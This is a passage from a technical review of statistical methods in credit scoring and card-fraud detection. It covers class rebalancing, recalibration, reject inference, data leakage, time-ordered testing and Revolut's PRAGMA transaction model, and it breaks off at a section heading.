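x_new = x₁ + λ(x₂ − x₁), with λ drawn evenly between 0 and 1

If the first defaulter earns €1,800 a month and uses 90% of her credit limit, the second earns €2,200 and uses 70%, and λ is 0.25, the artificial defaulter earns €1,900 and uses 85%. The program repeats this until there are as many defaulters as the analyst wants, often as many as there are good borrowers. Columns such as "rents" or "owns" have no values in between, so they need a modified version of the method. The analyst has to set aside the test data before creating artificial defaulters, or near-copies of the test borrowers will end up in the training data.

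Class weighting multiplies the training penalty for errors on defaulters, usually by the ratio of non-defaulters to defaulters, without adding synthetic borrowers to the data. With a default rate of 2%, the weight is 49, so 20 defaulters count as much as 980 non-defaulters.

A model trained this way estimates risk as if half of all borrowers default. If it fits well, its odds of default are 49 times too high, so a PD of 2% becomes 50% and a PD of 6% becomes 76%. The ranking of applicants doesn't change, however, so refusing everyone above 50% after rebalancing rejects the same people as refusing everyone above 2% before it. Much of the apparent success of rebalancing comes from this shift. At a cut-off of 50%, an ordinary model of rare defaults identifies almost no defaulters and a rebalanced one identifies many, but lowering the ordinary model's cut-off has the same effect as rebalancing.

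### Whether rebalancing improves the ranking

SMOTE mostly doesn't help a strong model. Intharah and colleagues tested it on many datasets, using several measures. On a measure that depends on the cut-off and rewards finding both classes, SMOTE beat unaltered data in 83.5% of the pairings of dataset and model. On AUC, it did so in only 49.7%. With random forests (averages of many separately grown trees) or gradient boosting, unaltered data with a tuned cut-off beat SMOTE even on the first measure, and class weights did no better or worse than SMOTE.

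Weaker models seem to benefit from SMOTE. Intharah and colleagues cite a 2019 benchmark by Kovács on 104 datasets, in which SMOTE raised the average AUC of a single decision tree from 0.812 to 0.881. The benchmark did not include strong ensembles or class weighting, so it provides little evidence about whether SMOTE would help a bank that already uses gradient boosting.

The literature on SMOTE also looks more favourable than it should. Of 69 studies in the review that proposed a new method, 68 concluded that their method was the best overall. The exception was also the only one that registered its protocol in advance.

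There is less evidence from credit data. In *Finding the Sweet Spot*, Chia (2025) used XGBoost with ADASYN on data from 97,243 borrowers, 7% of whom defaulted. ADASYN is a variant of SMOTE that creates more artificial defaulters where real ones are surrounded by borrowers who repaid. Adding one artificial defaulter for each real one raised the AUC by 0.77%, or about 0.005, to 0.678, while adding three for each real one lowered it by 0.48%.

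The evidence for the gain is probably weaker than the reported p-value of 0.017 suggests. Chia picked the best of nine rebalanced versions using a single test set, and a standard correction for nine comparisons would raise the p-value to about 0.15. Every version, including the baseline, also used class weights, so the comparison shows only what rebalancing adds to them. Using real mortgage data, Papalamprou found in *Addressing class imbalance in probability-of-default modeling* that economically sensible variables improved the ranking substantially and that resampling added little once analysts had built them. A lender with a few hundred defaults would probably gain more from an analyst's week of work on such variables than from a week on resampling.

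### Distorted probabilities and their repair

The clearest evidence that correcting for class imbalance can do harm comes from medicine, where rare outcomes pose the same statistical problem. In *The harm of class imbalance corrections for risk prediction models*, van den Goorbergh, van Smeden and colleagues (2022) simulated 24 scenarios with 2,500 or 5,000 patients and fitted logistic regressions to each. Undersampling, oversampling and SMOTE did not raise the median AUC in any scenario. Undersampling often lowered it, which is unsurprising because it discards most of the data.

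The predicted probabilities were far too high. When the outcome occurred in 1% of patients, every method raised the log-odds (z in the logistic formula) by a median of at least 4.5, which turns a true risk of 1% into a prediction of about 48%. Refitting the constant term on the original data removed almost all of the average error. After SMOTE, however, the predictions were also too spread out, which changing the constant can't fix.

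In *The Hidden Cost of Resampling*, Liu (2026) found much milder damage in random forests and gradient boosting. Liu measured the average gap between predicted and observed rates across ten bands of predicted probability.

| Training data | Mean AUC | Mean calibration gap |
|---|---|---|
| Untouched | 0.850 | 0.052 |
| Class weights | 0.861 | 0.058 |
| SMOTE | 0.867 | 0.061 |
| Undersampling | 0.839 | 0.186 |
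| SMOTE, then Platt scaling | 0.848 | 0.021 |

Four of Liu's five datasets had between 24% and 35% positive cases, so balancing them didn't shift the probabilities much. Only one dataset was about credit. On its 1,000 loans, SMOTE widened the gap from 0.093 to 0.100 and undersampling widened it to 0.181. In the one dataset where positive cases were rare, undersampling left about 50 rows to train on and the gap rose from 0.008 to 0.395.

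Liu recommends SMOTE followed by recalibration, but his own results only weakly support it. After he set aside 30% of the training data for Platt scaling, SMOTE no longer had an advantage in AUC. A lender with 20 defaults would have to set aside about six of them. Liu also didn't recalibrate the model trained on the original data, so part of the improvement from 0.052 to 0.021 may not come from SMOTE.

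After class weighting or undersampling, a lender can instead undo the shift with a formula that needs no held-out loans. If p is the default rate in the rebalanced data, q the real default rate and s the model's output, then

corrected PD = (q/p)s / [(q/p)s + ((1 − q)/(1 − p))(1 − s)]

If rebalancing raises the share of defaulters from q = 2% to p = 50%, the correction turns a predicted default probability of 76% back into 6%. Liu found that this correction fails after SMOTE, because SMOTE changes the defaulters' characteristics as well as their number. Intharah and colleagues cite a 2025 simulation study by Carriero and co-authors in which even data-driven recalibration could not always undo the damage to predicted probabilities. A lender that needs PDs for pricing or reserves has little reason to rebalance.

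### Learning only from accepted applicants

A bank never sees whether the applicants it refused would have repaid, and data on more defaults wouldn't fill that gap. Suppose a lender used to refuse people with irregular incomes unless a loan officer noticed that they had large savings, which nobody recorded. The few irregular earners who got loans repay well. A new model trained on the lender's past loans therefore treats irregular income as low risk and approves many applicants who have no savings.

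Missing outcomes for rejected applicants are less of a problem when past lending decisions depended only on recorded variables. A logistic regression can then, in principle, still learn the right relationship between those variables and default. But it has to extrapolate to applicants riskier than any in its training data, which tree-based models such as XGBoost can't do.

Missing outcomes for rejected applicants affect testing as well as training. If a bank tests a new model on accepted borrowers, whom the old model had already scored as safe, the new model's losses may look far lower than they will be among all applicants.

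Reject inference is the name for methods that try to fill the gap, and each one replaces the missing outcomes with an assumption:

- The crudest method labels every refused applicant as a defaulter. It works only if the old model almost never refused a good applicant.
- Hard cut-off augmentation scores the refused applicants with a model trained on accepted ones and labels those above a threshold as defaulters. Any error in that model passes into the new training data.
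- Parcelling sorts refused applicants into bands by score and labels a share of each band as defaulters, usually a larger share than among accepted borrowers with the same scores. The analyst has to guess how much larger.
- Reweighting adds no labels. It gives more weight to accepted borrowers who resemble the refused ones, and it can do nothing about types of applicant whom the bank never accepted.
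- Heckman's two-stage model estimates the acceptance decision and the repayment outcome together, allowing for an unrecorded factor that affects both. It suits the example of the hidden savings but does badly when the old decisions followed a good scorecard closely.
- A lender can also use a credit bureau score as a stand-in for the missing outcome.

To check any of these assumptions, a bank has to approve some applicants at random and wait to see whether they repay, because its own records are not enough.

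### Randomly approved microloans in Spain

The online lender Monedo approved 1,967 loan applications in Spain at random. *Fighting Sampling Bias* (Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues, 2024) used data on these loans and on 39,579 accepted and 18,047 refused applications. A loan counted as bad if the borrower was behind for at least three consecutive months. The bad rate was 39% among the accepted applicants and 66% in the random sample, or roughly 1,300 loans. Random approval gives the best evidence available, but the lender loses money on the bad loans, and those losses are easier to bear on microloans than on mortgages.

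The researchers, several of whom had worked for Monedo, also proposed their own method, bias-aware self-learning. It first discards two groups of refused applicants: those least like the accepted applicants, because any labels for them would be too unreliable, and those most like the accepted applicants, because they add little information. A simple logistic regression then scores random batches of the rest and labels only the applicants with the most extreme scores, marking more of them bad than good. XGBoost trains on the enlarged data, and the cycle repeats until the results stop improving.

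The table shows how models trained with each method performed on the random sample. The last column gives the share of loans that would have been bad if the lender had accepted the safest-looking 20% to 40% of applicants.

| Treatment of refused applicants | AUC | Bad loans among those accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore them | 0.798 | 23.9% |
| Label all as bad | 0.668 | 31.4% |
| Labels from bureau scores | 0.798 | 25.1% |
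| Hard cut-off augmentation | 0.803 | 24.6% |
| Heckman's two-stage model | 0.803 | 23.8% |
| Parcelling | 0.804 | 24.0% |
| Reweighting | 0.804 | 23.5% |
| Bias-aware self-learning | 0.817 | 22.1% |

The established methods barely improved AUC, and some increased the share of bad loans. An AUC measured on this random sample has a standard error of about 0.01 by the Hanley–McNeil formula, so their gains of 0.005 or 0.006 could easily be noise. The gain of 0.018 from self-learning is more convincing, though the method's inventors measured it at only one lender. Kozodoi and colleagues themselves call reject inference a hard problem with modest potential.

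They had much more success with testing. When they tested models on accepted borrowers alone, the estimated AUC was typically off by 0.123, far more than the difference between any two good models in the credit benchmark. Their alternative, Bayesian evaluation, adds the refused applicants to the test data and draws a random outcome for each, using the PD from the old scorecard. It then averages the AUC over many such draws. This reduced the typical error to 0.011.

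Guesses from a biased scorecard help so much because an imperfect guess about the refused applicants is still better than leaving them out, which amounts to assuming that they resemble the accepted ones. In simulations, the method beat testing on accepted borrowers even when the researchers added a lot of noise to the old scores. But it needs accepted and refused applicants from the same period, in the same proportions as among real applicants.

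Kozodoi and colleagues estimated that using better testing to choose how many applicants to accept would raise the return per dollar lent by up to 5.7 percentage points, and that self-learning would raise it by up to 2.1 points. They based these figures on loan amounts and interest rates typical of small American loans, not on Monedo's accounts.

A retail bank is very different from a lender where 39% of loans go bad. In simulations where most applicants were bad risks, self-learning helped when the lender accepted fewer than 20% of applicants, and helped most when 2% to 5% of accepted loans went bad. It helped less when good and bad applicants overlapped heavily. Heckman's model did better when loan officers overrode more than about a fifth of the scorecard's decisions. Both new methods also require the lender to keep data on people it turned away, which raises privacy problems.

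### Thin files and borrowed models

None of this lengthens an individual applicant's credit record, so a bank assessing someone with a short record needs other data about them, such as current-account transactions or records of phone or internet use. Baesens and colleagues also list psychometric tests, text, social media posts and links between borrowers. They suggest that such sources may allow accurate scores for people whose short histories would otherwise exclude them from credit.

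A higher AUC across all customers wouldn't establish that, because most customers have ordinary credit files. The lender has to compare the scores with and without the new data among thin-file applicants alone. But it has usually refused most of them, and the few it accepted may have had some other strength, such as the savings in the earlier example. New data sources can make this problem worse. Kozodoi and colleagues suggest that sampling bias may grow with the number of variables, and their corrections made more difference with thousands of variables than with a few.

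A lender without enough defaults of its own can also use a model from another portfolio, such as its credit-card scorecard for a new car loan. The default rate will probably differ, and the lender can adjust for this with the formula that undoes class weighting. If the old portfolio had a default rate of 4% and the lender expects 1.5% on the new one, a PD of 10% becomes 3.9%.

Tasche (2025) says in *Recalibrating Binary Probabilistic Classifiers* that the formula is popular in credit risk, partly because multiplying every PD by the same factor can produce impossible values. For example, doubling a PD of 60% gives 120%. The formula needs only an estimate of the new portfolio's default rate, not individual outcomes, and it keeps applicants in the same order.

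This adjustment is correct only if defaulters and good borrowers in the new portfolio each resemble their counterparts in the old one. Tasche shows that many other adjustments produce the same average PD but give individual borrowers different PDs, and we can't tell from the average alone which is right. If people default on car loans for different reasons than on cards, the model will rank borrowers wrongly, and a recalibration that preserves their order can't fix that. For example, the foundation models that Loza and colleagues tested on a second group of home-equity borrowers all did worse on that group.

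### Synthetic and distilled data

Distillation replaces a large dataset with a small artificial one that trains a model almost as well. In *Class-Imbalanced-Aware Adaptive Dataset Distillation for Scalable Pretrained Model on Credit Scoring*, Li, Zheng and colleagues (2025) reduced four public credit datasets, the largest with 150,000 borrowers, to between 10 and 900 artificial rows each. Their program adjusts the artificial rows until a simple model fitted to them predicts the real borrowers' outcomes well. Models given about 1% as many rows as the original data had AUCs close to those of models given the full data.

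Li and colleagues also report that a distillation method that puts more emphasis on defaults raised TabPFN's AUC by 2.5%. The comparison is with other distilled data, not the original loans. TabPFN did better than tree models on small random samples of real borrowers but worse on the distilled rows.

Distilled datasets were mainly meant to fit large loan books into the original TabPFN, but TabPFN-3's much higher row limit has largely removed that need. They might also let a bank share synthetic rows when it couldn't share real ones. But rows optimised to reproduce real borrowers' outcomes could still reveal something about those borrowers, so the bank would have to test for this before sharing them. Distillation also needs a large dataset to start from, so a lender with 20 defaults could benefit only if a larger lender did the distilling and shared the result.

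## Tests of card-fraud detectors

The fraud detector in the earlier example had a precision of only about 7%, because fraud is rare. Even a better detector raises mostly false alarms. At a fraud rate of 0.17%, 1,000,000 payments include 1,700 frauds. A detector with a recall of 90% and a false-positive rate of 0.5% (the share of honest payments it flags) catches 1,530 of them but also flags about 4,990 honest payments, so its precision is about 23%. Accuracy is as misleading here as it is for loans, because a program that labels every payment honest has an accuracy of 99.83%, higher than the detector's 99.48%.

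AUC is a better measure than accuracy, but it is still insensitive to most false alarms. Suppose an improved detector keeps the 90% recall but flags only 0.1% of honest payments instead of 0.5%. Its precision rises from 23% to 61%, which makes a big difference to investigators and to customers whose cards stop working. But the AUC may hardly change, because the false-positive rate has fallen by only 0.4 percentage points.

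Researchers therefore prefer measures built from precision and recall, which give no credit for the mass of honest payments that nobody would have flagged. The commonest is average precision. It sorts the payments from riskiest to safest, lowers the cut-off one payment at a time, and adds up

AP = Σ (Rₙ − Rₙ₋₁) Pₙ

where Rₙ and Pₙ are the recall and precision among the n riskiest payments. If there are two frauds and the model ranks them first and fourth, AP is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 2/4 = 0.75. Random ranking scores about the fraud rate, here 0.0017, so an AP of 0.5 can be a good result. For the same reason, an AP from one dataset means little beside an AP from another with a different fraud rate.

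Average precision also covers cut-offs that no bank would use. Many studies also report recall within a fixed alert budget, such as the riskiest 0.5% of payments. If 0.17% of payments are fraudulent, even a perfect detector that flagged 0.5% of payments would have a precision of only 34%.

### Two days in September 2013

Popova and Gardi (2025), in *Credit Card Fraud Detection*, call one public dataset the most widely used in the field. It contains 284,807 payments that European cardholders made over two days in September 2013, of which 492 were fraudulent. To protect privacy, the publishers replaced all the original variables except the amount and time with 28 principal components, which are weighted combinations of those variables with no stated meaning.

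Two days are too short to show how fraud changes over months. The data also have no card identifier, so a model can't compare a payment with the cardholder's past behaviour, which is how banks spot many frauds. With only 492 frauds in the data, a test set contains few of them. Popova and Gardi held out a quarter of the data for testing, which included 123 frauds. Their random forest caught 97 and XGBoost caught 94. The margin of error on either recall is about seven percentage points, so a difference of three frauds is almost no evidence of which model is better.

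Popova and Gardi also show how much the mix of payments in the test set matters:

| Training data for the random forest | Test data | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Real mix | 94% | 79% |
| Undersampled to half fraud | Half fraud | 91% | 99% |
| Undersampled to half fraud | Real mix | 8% | 96% |
| SMOTE, after the split | Real mix | 40% | 84% |

The same training method produced both the 91% and the 8%. On the real mix, the forest raised about 11 false alarms for every fraud it caught. Reporting only the half-fraud test would have made the detector look excellent. The 96% recall may also be too high, because Popova and Gardi seem to have balanced the full dataset and then split it separately. If so, some of the frauds in the real-mix test were also in the training data.

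### Artificial frauds in the test set

A worse error is to run SMOTE, which creates artificial frauds with values between those of real ones, before setting aside the test data. Suppose one thief spends €100 after two other payments in the past hour, and another spends €140 after six. SMOTE might create an artificial fraud of €138 after 5.8 payments. If a random split then puts the €140 fraud in the test set and the artificial one in the training set, the model is tested on a fraud almost identical to one it was trained on. Splitting the data first prevents this because SMOTE can't use the frauds in the test set.

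This leak is very large in the 2013 data. To match the 284,315 honest payments, SMOTE has to create about 577 artificial frauds for each real one. After a random split, nearly every fraud in the test set is artificial, and the training set contains hundreds of others made from the same real frauds.

Hayat and Magnier (2025), in *Data Leakage and Deceptive Performance*, reviewed 20 published approaches and found this error, or signs of it, in many of them. Several report recalls above 99%. One, which rescaled the data and ran SMOTE before splitting, reports that XGBoost caught every fraud. Some of the review's verdicts are guesses because the papers don't give the order of their steps, which Hayat and Magnier count as a fault in itself. They also criticise papers that ignore time by splitting data randomly or sacrifice precision for recall. They are less convincing when they treat a lack of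 rebalancing as a flaw, since SMOTE mostly doesn't help a strong model.

They then deliberately made the mistake of running SMOTE on the whole dataset before splitting it, and trained a very simple neural network on the result. With no hidden layer, the network was little more than a logistic regression, yet it had a recall of 93.9% and a precision of 97.6%. With four hidden neurons, recall reached 98.3%. With 16, recall was 99.9% and precision 99.2%, better than most of the elaborate systems in the review.

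Even without the leak, that precision would be misleading, because half the payments in the test set were fraudulent. With that mix, a recall of 99.9% and a precision of 99.2% imply a false-positive rate of about 0.8%. At the dataset's real fraud rate, the same detector's precision would be about 18%.

Hayat and Magnier didn't also run their network with the data split before resampling, so their experiment doesn't measure how much of the 99.9% came from the leak. Kabane (2024), in *Impact of Sampling Techniques and Data Leakage on XGBoost Performance*, made that comparison with XGBoost on the same data and found significantly lower results when resampling came after the split. Leakage also occurs outside fraud research. *The Hidden Costs of 99% Accuracy* (2026) cites Kapoor and Narayanan's catalogue of 294 papers in 17 fields with some form of documented leakage.

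### Labels that arrive late

Even with a clean split of the 2013 data, the test conditions would still be far from those a bank faces. *Credit Card Fraud Detection* (Dal Pozzolo, Boracchi and colleagues, 2018) describes what a realistic test involves. The researchers worked with a payments company and used more than 75 million online payments, about 0.2% of them fraudulent. The public dataset is a small, anonymised part of the same collection.

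Dal Pozzolo and colleagues describe a system in which simple rules block the most blatant frauds and a model then ranks the payments that have gone through. Investigators call the owners of the riskiest cards, up to 100 a day in the experiments. The labels from these calls come quickly but cover only payments that looked suspicious. For all other payments, the company waits for cardholders to complain and, after a set period, assumes that undisputed payments were honest. The researchers criticize most other studies for giving the model every label the next day, which ignores both the delay and the limited coverage of the investigators' calls.

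The researchers measured what share of the 100 cards checked each day had been defrauded. On a day with only 50 defrauded cards, that share can't exceed 50%, so a detector that finds 40 of them scores 40%, which is 80% of the maximum. They also hid the card number from the model, because a thief in the historical data may use the same card for days and the model could learn to recognise it. In practice, a company blocks the card after the first confirmed fraud.

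The best method in the study trained one random forest on the investigators' answers and another on the delayed labels, then averaged the two scores. It found more defrauded cards than a single forest trained on both kinds of label together, in which the many old labels outweighed the few recent answers. A forest trained on the investigators' answers alone also found more defrauded cards than the forest trained on both. It ranked suspicious payments well but ordinary ones poorly, which gave it by far the worst AUC, so a company that chose its detector by AUC would have rejected it.

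The investigators' answers are a biased sample because the old model was used to choose whom they called. The usual statistical correction gives less weight to overrepresented kinds of payment. Here it made the detector worse, because those payments are the ones that look like fraud.

Delays in labelling matter because fraudsters change tactics and customers change habits. To test the effect of such changes, Dal Pozzolo and colleagues joined payments from pairs of non-adjacent months, which created a sudden change in the middle of the data. The share of checked cards that had been defrauded fell by 12.5% for a model that relied on delayed labels and by 7.7% for the combined method.

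They assumed a delay of only 7 or 15 days. But chargebacks can arrive months after a payment, according to *TRIDENT-Seq* (Han, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), a study from the payments company Ant International. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) describes waiting periods of 120 days or more as common when payment firms evaluate fraud models. After such a wait, the bank is measuring how well its detector handled fraud from months earlier.

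Fraud labels can arrive late or not at all. If the bank blocks a payment, there may be no chargeback to show whether the payment was fraudulent, just as a lender doesn't learn whether a refused applicant would have repaid. *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* (2026) separates the two cases. If the delay doesn't depend on the model's decision or the true label, the measured performance is only out of date. If the model's decision determines which labels arrive, the measurement is biased, and waiting longer doesn't remove the bias.

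Checking some payments at random would give unbiased labels, as Monedo's random approvals did for loans. But at a fraud rate of 0.2%, 100 random checks a day would find about one fraud every five days. Dal Pozzolo and colleagues doubt that investigators would agree to do this, because every random check takes the place of a check on a suspicious card.

### Training on earlier payments and testing on later ones

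Most of the recent comparisons use IEEE-CIS, a public collection of 590,540 online card payments, 3.5% of them fraudulent. The payments span about six months, which is long enough for researchers to train a detector on earlier payments and test it on later ones.

Uddin (2026), in *When Does Shapley-Guided Ensembling Help?*, tested fraud detectors with unusual care. Uddin trained the models on the first 60% of the payments, chose their settings on the next 20% and tested them on the last 20%. Everything was fixed before anyone looked at the test labels. Each payment's history features, such as the number of payments with the same card in the past day, used only earlier payments. To check this, Uddin removed the later data and recomputed the features, which didn't change.

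| Model | Extra use of earlier payments | AP | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost | None beyond the history features | 0.503 | 0.891 |
| LSTM | Reads up to eight earlier payments with the card in order | 0.353 | 0.840 |
| Transformer | Weighs up to 16 earlier payments with the card against each other | 0.385 | 0.832 |
| Graph network | Passes information along links from earlier payments with the same card, or the same region and product type | 0.376 | 0.832 |
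| Graph network without links | None beyond the history features | 0.393 | 0.843 |

Boosted trees clearly outperformed the other types of model. Reading the sequence of payments raised the AP of the LSTM and the Transformer by about 0.017 each, but these gains were not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The links in the graph produced no detectable improvement. A plausible reason is that the history features already contained most of the useful information in the sequences and links, though Uddin didn't test this. Uddin also tried to improve on XGBoost by combining it with the LSTM, using the agreement between their explanations to set the weight given to each. The combination scored 0.5045 and XGBoost alone scored 0.5025, a difference well within the margin of error.

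The paper also corrects an earlier version, in which Uddin had split the payments at random and half the links in the graph ran from later payments to earlier ones. When Uddin rebuilt that design, XGBoost had an AP of 0.854 and the graph network 0.654. With a split by time, these fell to 0.510 and 0.312. The two designs have different test payments, so the split may not explain the whole drop, but the drop is far larger than any difference between models in the table. Random splitting probably puts payments from the same stolen card in both the training and test data.

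Ignoring time order seems to be a worse problem for fraud data than for most data. *Which Leakage Types Matter?* (2026) examined 129 time-ordered datasets and found that doing so raised AUC by an average of 0.023 where the data changed over time, and by almost nothing where they didn't.

Even the careful result overstates in some ways how well a detector would work at a bank. At the cut-off Uddin chose, XGBoost caught 44% of the frauds, and 57% of the payments it flagged were fraudulent. With the same recall and false-positive rate, that share would be about 7% at the 0.2% fraud rate in Dal Pozzolo and colleagues' data, so a bank would need a much stricter cut-off. About 98% of the test payments came from cards that also appeared in training, so the test provides little evidence about new customers. Uddin also left no gap between the training and test periods, which assumes that every label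 is available immediately. A gap of 120 days would use up about two-thirds of the dataset.

Performance also varied a lot from week to week. XGBoost's AP was 0.42, 0.56, 0.47, 0.49 and 0.57 across five consecutive blocks of the test period. AP didn't decline steadily, but a bank that tested a detector on only one of these blocks could easily have misjudged it. *Leakage Safe Graph Features for Interpretable Fraud Detection in Temporal Transaction Networks* (2026) reports a steeper fall in a network of transactions that weren't card payments, where a random forest with graph features had an AP of 0.925 on validation data and 0.537 on later data. Some of that fall comes from the lower share of illicit transactions in the later period, which reduces AP by itself.

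Boosted trees also did best in other studies of IEEE-CIS. In *Temporal Heterogeneous Graph Transformer for Credit Card Fraud Detection*, Yan (2026) compared gradient boosting with a Transformer on 150,000 payments in time order. The Transformer received the card, address, device and other shared attributes as separate inputs. Average precision was 0.468 for boosting and 0.416 for the Transformer. The gap was smaller among the payments investigators would check, as the 5% ranked riskiest contained 49.7% of the frauds under boosting and 47.1% under the Transformer. Although the model is called a graph Transformer, it didn't pass information between payments, so the study is only a weak test of graph methods.

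In *Validation-Stage Combinatorial Fusion Analysis for Imbalanced Credit-Card Fraud Detection* (2026), Han and Wu measured an AP of 0.648 for LightGBM, another form of gradient boosting, and 0.416 for TabNet, a neural network for tables. Averaging a random forest with two boosted models raised the AP to 0.670. They split the data at random, which they acknowledge as a limitation, so I would trust the ranking more than the scores. Adding artificial frauds, generated by a neural network they had trained, lowered XGBoost's AP from 0.640 to 0.556. Han and Wu write that the artificial frauds hurt every model, but in their own results TabNet improved from 0.416 to 0.521.

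Anomaly detectors are harder to rank because none of these comparisons includes one. They learn what normal payments look like and flag exceptions, such as a customer who suddenly spends differently from similar customers. They don't need fraud labels, so late chargebacks don't delay them, and in principle they can catch a new tactic. But honest customers also make unusual payments. If an anomaly detector flags 1% of the honest payments in the million above, its precision can't exceed 15%, even if it catches every fraud. Anomaly scores may be more useful as an extra input to models trained on labels than as a replacement for them, and Han and Wu cite work by Carcillo and co-authors in which the two complemented each other.

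The comparisons also leave out the tabular foundation models that led the credit benchmark. *SR-Fraud* (2026) did test a newer kind of system, which uses a language model to judge payments and to write rules from confirmed frauds. When the researchers replayed past payments in order, the system caught more fraud than tree models, including periodically retrained ones, while blocking the same number of payments. But a replay can't show what a thief would have done after being blocked, and payments the system would have stopped stay in the record and become part of the history for later decisions.

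### Counting money instead of payments

All these measures treat a missed fraud of $5 and one of $5,000 as equal. In *Class Weighting versus Amount Conditioning in Credit-Card Fraud Detection*, Wu (2026) instead measured dollar recall, the share of stolen money that the alerts cover, and dollar precision, the share of money in flagged transactions that is stolen. Wu used time-ordered splits of IEEE-CIS and Sparkov, a synthetic dataset, and asked whether to prioritize large frauds during training or only when sorting the alerts.

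Earlier studies had often mixed up two effects. If each fraud's training weight depends on its amount, frauds as a whole usually gain weight too, and any improvement could come from that. Wu kept the total fixed by giving each fraud the weight

w = s × log(1 + a) / (average of log(1 + a) over the training frauds)

where a is the amount and s is the number of honest payments per fraud. Ordinary class weighting gives every fraud the weight s, so the two methods differ only in how they share out the same total.

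The table shows XGBoost's results on IEEE-CIS. The dollar figures are for alerts on the riskiest 1% of payments.

| Method | AP | Dollar recall | Dollar precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| No weights | 0.548 | 18.8% | 89% |
| Class weights | 0.513 | 15.5% | 89% |
| Same total weight, shared by log amount | 0.514 | 18.0% | 89% |
| Weight equal to the amount | 0.444 | 24.2% | 68% |
| No weights, alerts sorted by score × amount | 0.307 | 38.4% | 33% |

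Class weighting made the detector worse, which fits the evidence from loan data on rebalancing. Distributing the weight by transaction amount recovered some of the lost dollar recall but didn't beat the unweighted model.

Ranking the plain model's alerts by score multiplied by payment amount, without retraining, doubled the amount of stolen money they covered. A $20 payment with a score of 0.9 gets 18 points, while a $2,000 payment with a score of 0.1 gets 200 and ranks higher. This burdens honest customers who make large purchases, because two-thirds of the money in the alerts is now legitimate. Multiplying the score by the square root of the amount is a reasonable compromise, covering 33.5% of the stolen money with an average precision (AP) of 0.457.

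On Sparkov, all five methods in the table caught about 99% of the stolen money with alerts on 1% of payments, but the synthetic frauds are too easy to find for this result to be encouraging. Sparkov is more useful for showing which inputs help detect fraud. Removing the raw amount lowered AP only from 0.930 to 0.907, but removing everything derived from it, such as the ratio of a payment to the customer's recent average, lowered AP to 0.336.

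Even dollar recall can overstate how much money a detector saves. The bank may recover part of a loss through a chargeback, thieves may already have the goods when an investigator calls, and each alert takes staff time and sometimes annoys a customer. Wu did not account for any of these factors.

Wu also tested whether each feature's influence on the model's predictions changed over time, using SHAP, which divides each prediction among the input features. Wu trained a model on the first three months of Sparkov, calculated each feature's share of the total influence in every later month, and measured the distance between consecutive months' shares, where zero means no change. The average distance was 0.012 for all payments, 0.043 for the riskiest 1% and 0.057 for actual frauds. Retraining the model every month raised these figures to 0.037, 0.061 and 0.074. A bank that monitored only the shares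 for all payments could miss larger changes in how its detector identifies fraud.

Part of that gap is probably noise from small samples. Each month had only 258 to 592 frauds, compared with samples of 2,000 from all payments, and the distance for all payments rose from 0.009 to 0.017 when Wu reduced the sample from 5,000 to 1,000. The frauds also came from a simulator, so the audit doesn't measure how fast real criminals change their methods. In Uddin's tests on real payments, tiny random changes to the inputs replaced about two of the ten most important features in a typical XGBoost explanation.

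A bank would have to wait for chargebacks to repeat Wu's audit on its own frauds. It could examine its riskiest alerts immediately, but each retraining would change which payments those were, so it would be hard to tell whether the fraud had changed or only the model.

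## What banks and card networks report about their own transaction models

Public fraud datasets cover a few months of payments and contain little about the people who made them. Banks and card networks have years of records on millions of customers, and since 2025 several have described transaction foundation models that they pretrained on those records. The companies tested these models mainly on private data.

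### How Revolut's model reads a customer's history

*PRAGMA* (Ostroukhov, Mikhailov and colleagues, 2026) describes a model from the digital bank Revolut, pretrained on 24 billion events from 26 million users in 111 countries over 25 months between 2023 and 2025. The events include card payments, transfers, trades, app activity and messages from the bank.

Each event consists of a time and a set of fields with values. For the earlier €240 headphones purchase, the fields might be the amount, the merchant category and a text description. The model turns each field name into one token, an entry in a fixed vocabulary, and each value into one or more tokens. It groups amounts into percentile buckets, so €240 and €245 probably share a token. It represents a merchant category as a single token and splits a description into word fragments. The vocabulary has about 60 field tokens and 28,000 value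 tokens.

The model also receives the hour, weekday and day of the month, plus the number of seconds t between this event and the customer's latest one, compressed as

8 ln(1 + t/8)

The model compresses the age of each event, so that an hour becomes 49, a day 74 and ten years 140. This preserves small differences between recent events and keeps old events from stretching the scale. One part of the network summarises each event separately. Another summarises slow-changing facts about the customer, such as their plan and the date they first added money. A third combines these summaries, using up to 6,500 events.

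During pretraining, the program hides 15% of individual tokens, 10% of whole events and all values of 10% of the fields, and the network predicts what is hidden. If the program hides the merchant category of the headphones purchase, the network uses the rest of that event and the customer's other events to give each possible category a probability. Training then adjusts the weights to raise the probability of the true category. Pretraining needs no labels, which is its main attraction for a bank with few defaults.

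A bank can reuse the result in two ways. The cheaper one is to take the network's summary of a customer, a list of numbers called an embedding, and fit a logistic regression to it, which takes a couple of minutes. The other is low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes each large matrix of weights W and learns a small correction:

W′ = W + BA

If W has 1,024 rows and 1,024 columns, it contains about a million weights. If B has 8 columns and A has 8 rows, the correction contains only 16,384. Across the whole network, LoRA trains 2–4% as many weights as the model contains.

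### Large gains from an unknown baseline

When fine-tuned with LoRA, the largest version of PRAGMA, with a billion parameters, beat Revolut's task-specific models. For predicting defaults within the first 12 months of a credit product, its AUC was 12.4% higher and its area under the precision–recall curve, which is close to average precision, was 130.2% higher. For detecting fraud, its precision was 16.7% higher and its recall was 64.7% higher. The smallest version, with 10 million parameters, improved on the task-specific models by 6.2% in credit AUC and by only 0.3% in fraud precision.

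Ostroukhov and colleagues withhold the absolute figures as commercially sensitive. A gain of 12.4% could mean that AUC rose from 0.65 to 0.73 or from 0.80 to 0.90, which would be very different models. Outsiders can work out little more than that the old credit model's AUC was at most 0.89, since AUC can't exceed 1. The researchers call the old models strong but give little detail about them.

A more informative test compared the pretrained 100-million-parameter network with the same network trained from scratch on the labelled cases. Pretraining raised the credit AUC by 1.6% and fraud recall by 17.0%. The pretrained network beat the old models by 10.1% in AUC and 66.4% in recall, so without pretraining it would still have led by roughly 8% and 42%. Most of the improvement seems to come from giving a large network the raw history rather than from pretraining.

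PRAGMA scored 47.1% lower than Revolut's existing system at detecting money laundering, on a measure that gives extra weight to precision. The existing system uses links between customers, while PRAGMA processes each customer's history separately. The researchers tried only the method of reuse that takes less computation on this task, so LoRA, the other method, might have narrowed the gap.

### Five other models

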